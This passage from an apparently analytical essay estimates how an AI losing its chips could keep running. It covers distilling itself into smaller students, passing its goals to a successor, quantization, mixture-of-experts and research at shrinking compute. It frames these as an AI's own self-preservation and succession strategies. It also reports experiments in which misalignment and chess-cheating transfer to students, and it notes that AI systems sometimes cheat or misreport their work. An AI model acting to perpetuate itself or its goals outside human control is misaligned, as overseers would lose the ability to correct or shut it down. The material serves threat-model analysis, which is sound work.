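The formula for ordinary training compute, 6 × N × D, also holds for a student. For a student with 32 billion parameters that learns from one trillion tokens, this comes to

6 × (32 × 10^9) × 10^12 ≈ 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP

If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, 1,000 chips finish in 5.6 days. Ten chips take about a year and a half.

These times exclude the teacher's computation. In the cost formula that Busbridge and colleagues use, the teacher processes every token the student learns from, which takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. A teacher with 320 billion parameters, all active, would need 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP for a trillion tokens, more than three times as much as the student's own training. The whole job would take 24 days on 1,000 chips and 6.6 years on ten. Many of the ten chips would probably fail in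 that time, and the teacher might not even fit in their combined memory.

Distillation is therefore easiest while the AI still has many chips. An AI that expected to lose chips would do best to train students of several sizes early and store them. It could also save the teacher's outputs while it had plenty of chips, leaving only the student's training for later. An AI that waited until it was down to its last few machines would find distillation almost impossible.

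Fine-tuning on fewer than a million examples takes far less compute. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that training an 8-billion-parameter student on 400,000 of a teacher's solutions takes 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP, plus 8.5 × 10^20 for the teacher to write them. At the same speed per chip, ten chips could do both in about three and a half days. On-policy distillation then raised the student's score on AIME 2024 from 60% to 70% using another 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, which would take the ten chips about half a day. Real runs would take longer, because chips leave much of their arithmetic capacity idle when they generate text one token at a time. Alibaba reports that on-policy distillation for its Qwen3 models took 1,800 GPU hours, while RL took 17,920 and gave a lower score.

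If compute grows in proportion to the model's size and the number of examples, fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter student on 800,000 solutions would take around 3 × 10^21 FLOP, excluding the teacher's compute. That is about nine days on ten chips, and less than a sixtieth of the compute for the trillion-token run.

The low price depends on someone having already pretrained the student model. DeepSeek began with open models from Alibaba and Meta, and an AI with copies of such models could do the same. It would save most of the cost of training, but the student would keep whatever gaps in knowledge and dispositions its original developers had given it.

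### Whether the student shares the teacher's goals

An AI that wants its replacement to carry on its plans needs the student to inherit its dispositions as well as its skills. Some experiments suggest that dispositions can pass to a student without anyone intending it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it was obsessed with, for example, cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. Students trained on those numbers sometimes developed a preference for cats too, though the data never mentioned cats. The researchers called this subliminal learning.

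*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more complicated traits can pass from teacher to student in the same way. One teacher was altered so that it nearly always tried to cheat at a chess game it could not win fairly. Students trained only on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, against 10.9% for the unaltered model. Another teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. It did so 95.5% of the time and its students did so 23.5% of the time, while neither the teacher nor the students ever answered in French after a man's name. A skill also transferred when a student was trained on answers to unrelated questions from a teacher that could count letters with 95.2% accuracy. The student's own accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%.

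The transfer was incomplete in every case, and it depended on the teacher and student starting from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, and letter counting did not pass from Qwen to an Nvidia Nemotron model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports that three animal preferences did not transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

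An AI that distills itself into a smaller model can't meet this condition, because the smaller model has fewer parameters and so can't start from the same ones as its teacher. These experiments used teachers and students of equal size, and they give little reason to expect a smaller student to absorb the teacher's goals from unrelated data. Fine-tuning somebody else's open model would have the same drawback, since that model would also start from different parameters.

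The AI could still teach its goals openly, by including examples of decisions that express them. How reliably this would work is unclear. In experiments with a Llama model, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal* (2026) found that a misaligned teacher made its students more misaligned, but less misaligned than itself, while an aligned teacher could realign a misaligned student. The researchers suggest that the models' earlier safety training may explain the difference. If so, a misaligned AI that used a commercially trained model as its student would have to work against that training.

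An AI might therefore face the same problem with a successor that people face with it. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) questions the common assumption that a capable AI with its own goals would try to make itself more capable. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that the improved system might have different goals, so building it could defeat the original's purposes. The AI also could not count on undoing the mistake, because a successor whose goals had drifted would, Salib writes, want to keep its new ones. An AI might notice the drift in time if it could understand and monitor its own parameters, but how to do that is an unsolved problem.

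Salib said on a Lawfare podcast that the danger of runaway self-improvement is lower if AIs come to understand its risks before they are capable of it. An AI that gained the capability first, or that didn't much care whether its exact goals survived, might go ahead without hesitating.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposite view, arguing that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, since being smarter helps with almost any goal. This gives an AI a motive to improve itself, but it doesn't answer Salib's point that a smarter successor might use its intelligence for different goals.

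Salib's argument has less force against distillation than against self-improvement. A small student is usually weaker than its teacher, so the teacher can test, retrain or delete it while both are running. A teacher whose chips are failing may also have to choose between an imperfect successor and none, whereas an AI with a secure supply of chips can put off building a successor until it understands the risk.

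But this supervision ends when the teacher no longer fits on the remaining hardware. After that, any difference in goals that the tests had missed would be permanent and shared by every copy of the student. An AI that took this risk seriously would have a reason to first try the methods that change its own parameters least, such as storing them less precisely.

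## How much smaller do lower precision and sparse computation make a model?

Quantization keeps a model's parameters at roughly the same values, so an AI that quantized itself would change much less than one that trained a smaller student model. The simplest forms of quantization need no training. Sparse methods save computation rather than memory, because the model keeps all its parameters but uses only some of them for each token.

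### Memory and speed

The number of bits per parameter determines how much memory a model takes up:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

A trillion parameters at 16 bits take 2,000 gigabytes (GB), which fills 25 chips with 80 GB of memory each. At 4 bits they take 500 GB, which fits on seven chips.

The chips also have to read the parameters from memory to produce each token. For a model writing a single text, this sets an upper limit on speed:

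tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chips can read from memory in a second. If each chip reads 3,000 GB a second, the 25 chips running the 16-bit model could produce at most 37 tokens a second. Seven chips running the 4-bit version could produce up to 42, so the AI could lose 18 chips without slowing down. If it kept all 25, the limit would rise to 150. Real speeds are lower, partly because the chips have to exchange data.

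Several copies of an AI on the same chips can share one set of parameters, so each time the chips read the parameters from memory, they can use them for every copy. An additional copy needs extra memory only for its context, the record of the text it is working on, but it also uses some of the chips' arithmetic capacity. A population of copies therefore doesn't need a full set of chips for each one.

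The context can still take up a lot of memory. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters, not counting its lookup tables, whose main context record takes 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than in DeepSeek's first model. A million-token text takes 0.89 GB, whereas at the old rate it would have filled nearly five 80 GB chips. At 4 bits each, the 552 billion parameters would take 276 GB, about as much as the context records of 300 copies of the model each working on a million tokens.

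Lower precision explains only a small part of that fall, because going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the record by at most a factor of four. The remaining factor of more than 100 comes from design changes over several generations of DeepSeek's models, such as letting several layers share one record. *Double KV Cache Optimization on Apple Silicon* (2026) calculates that 4-bit storage without the latest of these changes would take about 3,470 bytes per token, roughly four times as much as V4.1-Flash uses. Storing the record at 4 bits reduces accuracy only slightly. In tests on models with up to 770 billion parameters, *BitDecoding-FP4* (2026) found that average scores with 4-bit storage were within half a point of those with 16-bit storage. DeepSeek still keeps the record of the most recent tokens at 8 bits, because that part is more sensitive to rounding.

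### How quantization works

The basic method divides the parameters into small groups and gives each group a scale. In *MobileMoE* (2026), for example, a group has 32 weights. Each weight w becomes a whole number q:

q = round(w / s)

Here s is the group's scale, and the model later uses s × q in place of w. With 4 bits, q can be any whole number from −8 to 7. If the largest weight in a group is 0.35, a scale of 0.05 covers the whole group. A weight of 0.12 is then stored as 2, and the model uses 0.10 in its place. If the group also contained a weight of 3.5, the scale would have to be 0.5, and the weight of 0.12 would round to zero.

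Smaller groups limit the damage that one large weight can do, but they need more scales, which take up memory. *QATFactory* (2026) describes two common 4-bit formats. MXFP4 has one 8-bit scale for every 32 weights, so each weight takes 4.25 bits on average. NVFP4 has one 8-bit scale for every 16 weights, which raises the average to 4.5 bits. In NVFP4, the trillion-parameter model would take about 563 GB and need an eighth chip.

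Early methods were designed to keep each rounded weight close to the original. GPTQ, published in 2022, is instead designed to preserve each layer's output. It runs sample text through the layer, and as it rounds some weights, it adjusts others to offset the error.

If the loss of quality is still too large, a developer can round the weights during training, so that the model learns values that still work after rounding. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the training algorithm has no slope to follow. *TernaryLM* (2026) explains that the standard solution is to ignore the rounding when calculating how to adjust the weights. MobileMoE's developers trained it this way on about 21 billion tokens, after about 6 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining.

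That is a small addition for a developer, but it might be hard for an AI short of chips. Training needs far more memory than running the finished model, even when much of the arithmetic uses 4 bits. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a training run that kept the weights at 16 bits and four further numbers per parameter at 32 bits. That comes to 18 bytes per parameter, so training a trillion parameters this way would fill 225 chips, compared with seven for running the 4-bit result. Some of these numbers could go into slower memory, but training would then take longer. The 4-bit arithmetic made Dory's training only about 20% faster than 16-bit training.

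Low precision can work for most of pretraining as well. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens in a 4-bit format. The model closely matched an 8-bit version but was slightly worse at programming.

Developers now release large models with 4-bit weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, trained to work with most of them stored at 4 bits. This saves memory and bandwidth, but on existing chips, multiplying a 4-bit number by an 8-bit number is no faster than multiplying two 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek estimates that future chips could do the 4-bit by 8-bit multiplication a third more efficiently, but an AI without new supplies would not have those chips.

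### What fewer bits cost

Reducing precision to 4 bits usually lowers accuracy a little. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 64.5% over six tests at 16 bits. The model scored 61.8% with its weights in the 4-bit format MXFP4, and 62.4% with them in a different format of almost the same size.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, studied how the cost depends on a model's training. They trained 465 models and compressed them to various precisions. This formula describes the increase in loss when a developer quantizes a model after training:

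increase in loss = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c)

D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the number of bits after compression. The other letters are fitted constants, and a and b are similar, so the damage depends mainly on the number of tokens per parameter. It also grows exponentially as the number of bits falls. The researchers suggest that a heavily trained model stores more information in each weight, so rounding destroys more. Beyond a certain point, extra training made the compressed model worse, though it still improved the uncompressed one.

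If this holds generally, an AI can't simply multiply the savings from a smaller model by the savings from fewer bits. Small models often match large ones because their developers trained them on far more data. Kumar and colleagues report that Meta's Llama-3-8B was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 20 for a model that makes the best use of its training compute. The two DeepSeek-V4 models, which work well at 4 bits, were trained on only about 21 and 113 tokens per parameter, so their success is weak evidence that a small, heavily trained model would compress as well.

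In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) challenge this explanation. They quantized hundreds of intermediate versions of models from six open training projects, with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the damage from 4-bit quantization stayed nearly constant over about 10 trillion tokens. It then rose sharply when the developers lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights.

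They also trained small models on between 10 and 100 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate at different times. The final damage was similar regardless of the amount of data. They think Kumar and colleagues mistook an effect of the learning-rate schedule for an effect of data. The later study is stronger evidence because it was larger and included controlled experiments, though its main controlled comparison used a model with only 160 million parameters.

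If the training schedule causes the damage, an AI training a successor could choose a schedule that leaves it easier to compress. This wouldn't help if the cause is the amount of data, because a small model needs that data to become capable. Averaging the weights of several versions of a model also reduced the damage, and an AI that had kept such versions could do this without further training. An AI that had only its final weights couldn't use either method on them.

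Below 4 bits, the penalty for lower precision rises quickly. Kumar and colleagues estimate that a model trained at less than 4 bits would have to be more than four times as large to reach the same loss, cancelling most of the memory savings. Their estimate is based on small models with a standard design, and they note that design changes can remove much of the penalty. The penalty may also be smaller for larger models. In *Mapping the Schedule x Bit-Width Boundary in Sub-100M Quantisation-Aware Training* (2026), the penalty at 4 bits was about ten times the penalty at 6 bits, but it shrank as models grew towards 100 million parameters.

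The most extreme designs limit each weight to two values (−1 and +1), which take one bit, or three (−1, 0 and +1), which take about 1.58 bits. According to *TernaryLM*, a two-valued model called BitNet predicted text competitively at moderate scale. Headline figures for such models can understate their size, because some parts may stay at higher precision. *Scaling Post-Training Ternarisation to Qwen3-8B* (2026), which converts the weights of an existing 8-billion-parameter model to three values, warns against describing the whole model as having 1.64 bits per parameter or claiming that such models always run faster than 16-bit ones.

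### How much a parameter can store

A weight stored in b bits can't hold more than b bits of information. If a trained model holds several bits of information per parameter, compressing it to fewer bits per parameter than that must lose some of the information.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge models store per parameter. They trained models on invented biographies with randomly chosen details, such as birthdays, universities and employers, so they knew exactly how many bits of information the facts contained. Models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter when trained on each fact about 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when trained on each fact 100 times. The models could answer questions about the facts, so they hadn't merely memorised sentences.

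Compressing these models to 8 bits did not reduce their capacity, but compressing them to 4 bits with GPTQ cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. A gigabyte of 16-bit weights held about 1 billion bits of facts, a gigabyte of 8-bit weights 2 billion, and a gigabyte of 4-bit weights only 1.4 billion. By this measure, an AI that needed to keep as many facts as possible should stop at 8 bits. This was a severe test, though, because the models were full of facts and had no training to prepare them for 4 bits.

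Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. The models memorized up to about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised this capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added bits were not used for memorization.

If a full model holds 3.6 bits of information per parameter, its memory can shrink by a factor of at most 4.4 from 16 bits per parameter without loss. If it holds 2 bits, the maximum is a factor of 8. Measured capacities vary, however. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per parameter for random labels, and *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found at least 2 bits per parameter in small sets of weights added to an existing model. Capacity evidently depends on what the model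 stores and how it is trained, so the factors of 4.4 and 8 are rough guides.

Most real models probably waste some of their capacity. When seven eighths of the training text was useless, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored only a twentieth as many useful facts as they did without the useless text, with each useful fact seen 100 times in training. When a special token marked the useful text, they stored half as many. An AI could therefore fit more expertise into a given amount of memory by choosing its training data well, but it would have to train a new model.

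### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into groups called experts. For each token, a small component called a router selects a few experts, and the model skips the rest. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token, so it does about 3% of the arithmetic it would do if it used them all.

Sparse computation doesn't reduce memory the way it reduces computation, because the next token may require any of the experts, so all of them have to be available. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters takes up 800 GB, so running even one copy requires ten 80 GB chips.

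The saving in bandwidth depends on how many texts the model processes at once. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives the average share of experts that a model has to read as

1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

where s is the total number of experts divided by the number active for each token, and b is the number of texts. If one expert in 32 is active, a single text needs about 3% of them. Thirty-two texts together need 64%, and a hundred need 96%. A lone copy gets the full benefit, while a large population on the same chips reads nearly everything but shares the cost.

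The parameters that a mixture of experts doesn't use for a given token still add to what the model knows. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, the total number of parameters predicted factual knowledge better than the number active per token. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less than ordinary models of the same total size, while using 8.8% of their parameters for each token. In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) found that mixtures of experts could outperform ordinary models that took up the same memory, in experiments with up to 5 billion parameters.

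*A Comprehensive Survey of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes keeping rarely used experts in slower storage. An AI with too few chips could do this, but it would run more slowly. At 4 bits, 49 billion active parameters take up 24.5 GB. A drive that reads 10 GB a second would need about two and a half seconds to supply them all for each token, which limits the AI to about 35,000 tokens a day. It would run faster if the chip's own memory held the parameters that every token uses. The number of chips an AI needs therefore depends partly on how fast it has to run.

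### Moving facts off the chip

A model can keep some of its facts outside the chips' memory. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has another 196 billion parameters in lookup tables, a design called Engram. The last few tokens determine which rows the model needs, so the system can fetch those rows from the computer's ordinary memory while the chips work on earlier layers. According to *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026), a typical lookup fetches only about 5 kilobytes per token for each layer that uses the tables.

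In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), larger lookup tables kept improving a model's predictions without extra computation, up to about 13 billion added parameters. The improvement followed a power law, so each gain of the same size required a much larger table. Larger tables may not help with every task. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) cites a study of scientific reasoning in which lookups improved the answers to some questions and made others worse.

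An AI could also search ordinary documents on a disk. The English Wikipedia has about 4.5 billion words, which fit easily on a cheap drive. Searching works well for rare facts, which models often fail to remember, but the AI has to know what to search for, and every page it reads adds to the computation and context memory it needs. The AI also has to understand what it reads, and skill at diagnosing a faulty machine has to be in the weights. Documents also can't supply the skills that chipmakers haven't written down.

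DeepSeek's results suggest that such limits remain. DeepSeek reports that even with its lookup tables and tools, V4.1-Flash still does worse than much larger models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. Looking things up can remove many facts from the chips, but probably not the knowledge needed to use those facts.

### Pruning and speculative decoding

Pruning deletes weights, or whole parts of a model, that contribute little, which can save both memory and arithmetic. Deleting scattered weights reduces memory by less than the share deleted, because the system has to record where they were. If an AI deleted half the weights of a 4-bit model and used one bit per position to record which were deleted, memory would fall by a quarter.

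Speculative decoding saves bandwidth. A small drafting model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together, so the large model may have to read its parameters only once for all of them. The drafting component of V4.1-Flash proposes five tokens at a time. This component takes up some memory, so speculative decoding makes an AI faster without reducing the number of chips needed to hold it.

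### Savings that an AI can make only once

The table shows the memory for the parameters of a trillion-parameter model, ignoring scales and context.

| Bits per parameter | Memory | Chips of 80 GB | Saving compared with 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 GB | 25 | none |
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 13 | 2× |
| 4 | 500 GB | 7 | 4× |
| 1.58 | 198 GB | 3 | 10× |
| 1 | 125 GB | 2 | 16× |

Going from 16 bits per parameter to 1 shrinks a model by at most a factor of 16, and an AI can do it only once. To get below one bit per parameter on average, it would have to delete parameters or make them share values. Developers have already made much of the reduction possible from lower precision. A model that stores its weights at 4 bits can shrink by at most another factor of 4 this way, and the capacity experiments suggest that it would lose knowledge well before reaching 1 bit.

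If a fifth of an AI's remaining chips failed each year and memory was what limited the AI, switching from 16 bits to 4 would cut the memory it needed to a quarter and make up for about six years of failures. An AI that already ran at 4 bits would have used up this saving.

The saving from lower precision should be counted once, not again every year. Epoch AI's calculation of which models fit on a gaming card already assumes about four bits per parameter, so further quantization would add much less than fourfold. The densing law is based on the number of parameters, regardless of how many bits each one uses, so moving from 16 bits to 4 adds a saving on top of that trend but doesn't make the trend steeper in later years.

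Lasting progress has to come from better designs and better training. DeepSeek reports that the V4.1-Flash base model roughly matches the larger V4 base model with a third as many parameters and a quarter as many active ones, and it attributes part of this gain to better training data. Nobody has established a limit on such gains comparable to the factor of 16. But DeepSeek had to train a new model on 45 trillion tokens to achieve them. With 16 billion active parameters, that training takes about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula. Ten chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, would need about 34 years to complete it.

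## Can efficiency keep improving while chips run out?

The efficiency gains of the past decade came while compute budgets for notable models were growing about fourfold a year. An AI cut off from new chips would instead have less compute every year. Its efficiency gains could slow because some methods save less when used at a smaller scale, and because it could run fewer experiments to find new methods.

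An AI that keeps its weights doesn't have to retrain, so neither problem matters much while it is only compressing its existing model. But the savings from compression run out, and after that the AI has to design and train new models.

### Gains that grow with compute

Researchers compare training methods by their compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance and a new method needs only C/f(C), the gain is f(C). Most estimates assume that f is the same at every scale, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* treats f as a function of compute. A gain is scale-dependent if f changes with C.

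The researchers began with a small transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from a change in how the model keeps its internal numbers in a stable range, and a newer way of encoding the positions of words gave 1.44-fold. The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, along with the gain from switching to the transformer itself, they would give a 21.7-fold improvement over the older design, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

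That older design was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and was standard before 2017. To find out whether the transformer's advantage grows with scale, the researchers trained both designs at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted this equation to each:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, 1.9 is the part of it that no model can remove, and A and α are constants for each design. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer benefits more from additional compute. Setting the two losses equal gives the gain:

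f(C) = k × C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ k × C^0.28

Here k is another constant. By this formula, cutting compute a hundredfold reduces the transformer's advantage by a factor of about 3.6. A transformer with mostly 2017 components had an exponent of 0.089, so later changes to its components hardly affected how the gain grows.

The other scale-dependent gain came from dividing compute better between parameters and data. An influential 2020 study recommended spending most additional compute on larger models, but the 2022 Chinchilla study found that data should grow as fast as parameters. Following the earlier advice therefore wasted more compute as budgets grew.

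Extrapolating these results to a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP gives the total gain over the LSTM of about 3,360 mentioned earlier. The move from the LSTM to the transformer contributes a factor of 352, the better division of compute 3.7, and everything else about 2.6. Because the factors multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms, and by that measure the first two changes, which both depend on scale, make up 88% of the total. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20. Over 11 years, that is a factor of 1.3 a year, compared with 2.1 when budgets grow.

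Efficiency growth of 1.3 times a year would barely offset the loss of a fifth of the chips each year, which requires growth of 1.25 times. But 10^16 FLOP is a tiny budget. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s uses that up in 25 seconds, and ten such chips could do 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, ten times the 2023 budget in the extrapolation. An AI with even a few working chips would therefore keep most of the benefit of the transformer. It would lose more of the benefit of methods that help only in the largest current training runs, which use around 10^26 FLOP.

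A more serious problem is that the AI has already had these gains. *On the Origin* illustrates this with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. An AI that is already a mixture-of-experts transformer can't make the switch again, so it needs methods that nobody has found yet. A growth rate measured against LSTMs is poor evidence of how many such methods there are.

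### How far to trust the extrapolation

The exact figures are uncertain. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figure requires extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude, which an essay from Epoch AI calls heroic. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction moves the total gain from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860. Researchers have also put much less effort into scaling LSTMs than transformers, and better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap.

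The experiments cover only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and only methods known by 2023. Later methods may depend on scale too. In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grew with compute. One estimated a 7x gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20x gain at 10^20, whereas *On the Origin* assumes a constant 2x. Forethought also thinks that reinforcement learning is probably scale-dependent, since a model has to succeed at a task sometimes before it can learn from rewards. Nobody has measured scale dependence in reinforcement learning as cleanly as in pre-training.

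Using an earlier version of the figures, Forethought estimates that efficiency doubled about every 13 months between 2017 and 2025 at a constant 10^18 FLOP, compared with every 7 months when compute grew as it actually did. Almost all of the progress at constant compute came from the switch to transformers.

There is also evidence of faster progress towards a fixed target. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5 times a year. Matching a fixed target is closer to what an AI would need to do to keep its present abilities, but people found these improvements while the industry was adding chips and researchers.

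### Better data

Scale is only one explanation for the high measured rates of progress. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold progress a year, it should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. Epoch AI thinks better training data explains much of the gap, an argument it credits to Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers used to train on raw web pages, but they now filter their text heavily and add material written by other models, much of it aimed at the tasks they care about. Millidge also noted in 2025 that changes to the algorithms themselves had begun to contribute more than in the preceding years, especially in reinforcement learning.

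Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea directly by training models with different combinations of public model designs and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP per model, the improvement in data was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, and the improvement in design to using 3.7 times as much. The two gains were largely independent. *On the Origin*, by contrast, puts the gain from data at no more than about 3 times. Part of the difference probably comes from the test, because Patel and Han scored their models on easy benchmark questions, and good data may help more with those than with predicting text in general.

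If data matters this much, an AI with few chips has better prospects. A run of 10^19 FLOP takes a single chip about seven hours, so the AI could keep testing new selections of data with almost no hardware. Small models also seem to benefit most from careful selection. Patel and Han suggest that a large model has enough capacity to learn from poor text as well as good, while a small one needs its training text chosen more carefully.

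The gains from filtering have a limit, because most of the collections tested are selections from the same web crawl. An AI working alone could write more text, but it couldn't learn from text how a particular turbine behaves when a bearing starts to fail. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that models can quickly check their own attempts at mathematics and programming, whereas fields such as biology may depend on slower and more expensive feedback from the real world. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that such limits would slow progress but not stop it from accelerating. That argument is about a growing AI industry, which would have far more opportunities to collect new data than an AI with a dwindling stock of machines.

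### Why new methods are hard to find on small machines

Some methods seem useless until someone tries them at a large scale. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes research on this by Jack Sanderson and others at XLab, a research group at the University of Chicago. They reviewed the history of language models and tested several improvements on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three improvements that help at every scale together raised efficiency about 3.5-fold. According to their review, the transformer, which helps only with a lot of compute, raises efficiency 10- to 50-fold in large models. Josephson's rough estimate is that advances that depend on compute in this way account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain.

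One example is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs for the text it is processing. When researchers introduced it in 2019, they tested it mainly on small models that had plenty of memory, so it seemed to offer little benefit. It became important once models were much larger. An AI looking for ways to use less memory would have an advantage over the researchers of 2019, because it would already be running a large model and could see what was using the memory.

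XLab's evidence is limited because the team ran its experiments at a single scale and relied on the literature to decide which methods depend on compute. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few runs are at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at leading laboratories now uses dozens or hundreds of Nvidia H100 chips. An AI with only a few hundred chips left might not be able to run many of these experiments.

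DeepSeek-V3 shows that a developer can get far with restricted hardware but still needs a lot of it. Its final training run took 2.8 million GPU hours, about a tenth of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. Ten chips would need about 32 years to complete that run. Josephson adds that the methods behind DeepSeek's largest savings work best at large scale.

Forethought describes the search for algorithmic improvements as a series of pools, each containing the improvements that matter at a certain scale of compute. More compute opens new pools and makes good methods easier to recognise. In 2026, even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM, because its advantage at this scale is large. An AI that was losing compute would return to scales that people have already searched for years. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*,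 make a similar point about constant hardware. If researchers made the easiest improvements at each new scale, finding more at an old scale may be much harder than the historical record suggests.

The pools also give a reason for optimism about efficiency. If compute grows a millionfold before an AI loses its suppliers, then in Forethought's picture there could be many improvements at that scale that nobody has had time to look for. An AI that started with a vast stock of recent chips could spend its first months looking for them.

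### Whether thought can replace experiments

Eth and Davidson argue that capable AI researchers could get around a shortage of compute for experiments. They could find bugs before a run begins, choose more informative experiments, stop a run as soon as the result is clear, and work on methods that take little training. They could also extrapolate from smaller models, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Every gain in training efficiency also reduces the compute needed for the next experiment.

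Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, more researchers can make up for missing compute. If it is below 1, the two have to grow together, and at 0 additional researchers achieve nothing without more compute.

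Over the period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. At face value, this gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would make researchers' thought a good substitute for compute. Whitfill and Wu then assumed that what matters is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those experiments became more expensive, because the models grew faster than the price of compute fell. On this assumption, the estimate is −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

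The data can't show which assumption is right. It consists of 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most of them, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this could badly distort the second estimate, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed.

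The pessimistic assumption also fits a company at the frontier better than an AI trying to survive. A company that becomes twice as efficient uses the compute it saves to build a better model, so its next full-scale experiment needs as much compute as the last one. If an AI is only trying to get the same ability from fewer chips, each improvement reduces the compute a full-scale experiment needs, as Eth and Davidson expect. This partly makes up for the chips the AI has lost.

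### AI systems as researchers

An AI without human researchers would have to do all of this work itself. Companies report that their systems already do a lot of it. According to Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI and Anthropic, AI systems wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits at the start of 2025. Anthropic also reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. These are the company's own measurements, and they cover how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work goes.

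Measured efficiency gains from such systems have sometimes been modest. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found algorithmic improvements and cut a language model's training time by 1%. Chan and colleagues note that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misreport their work. GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

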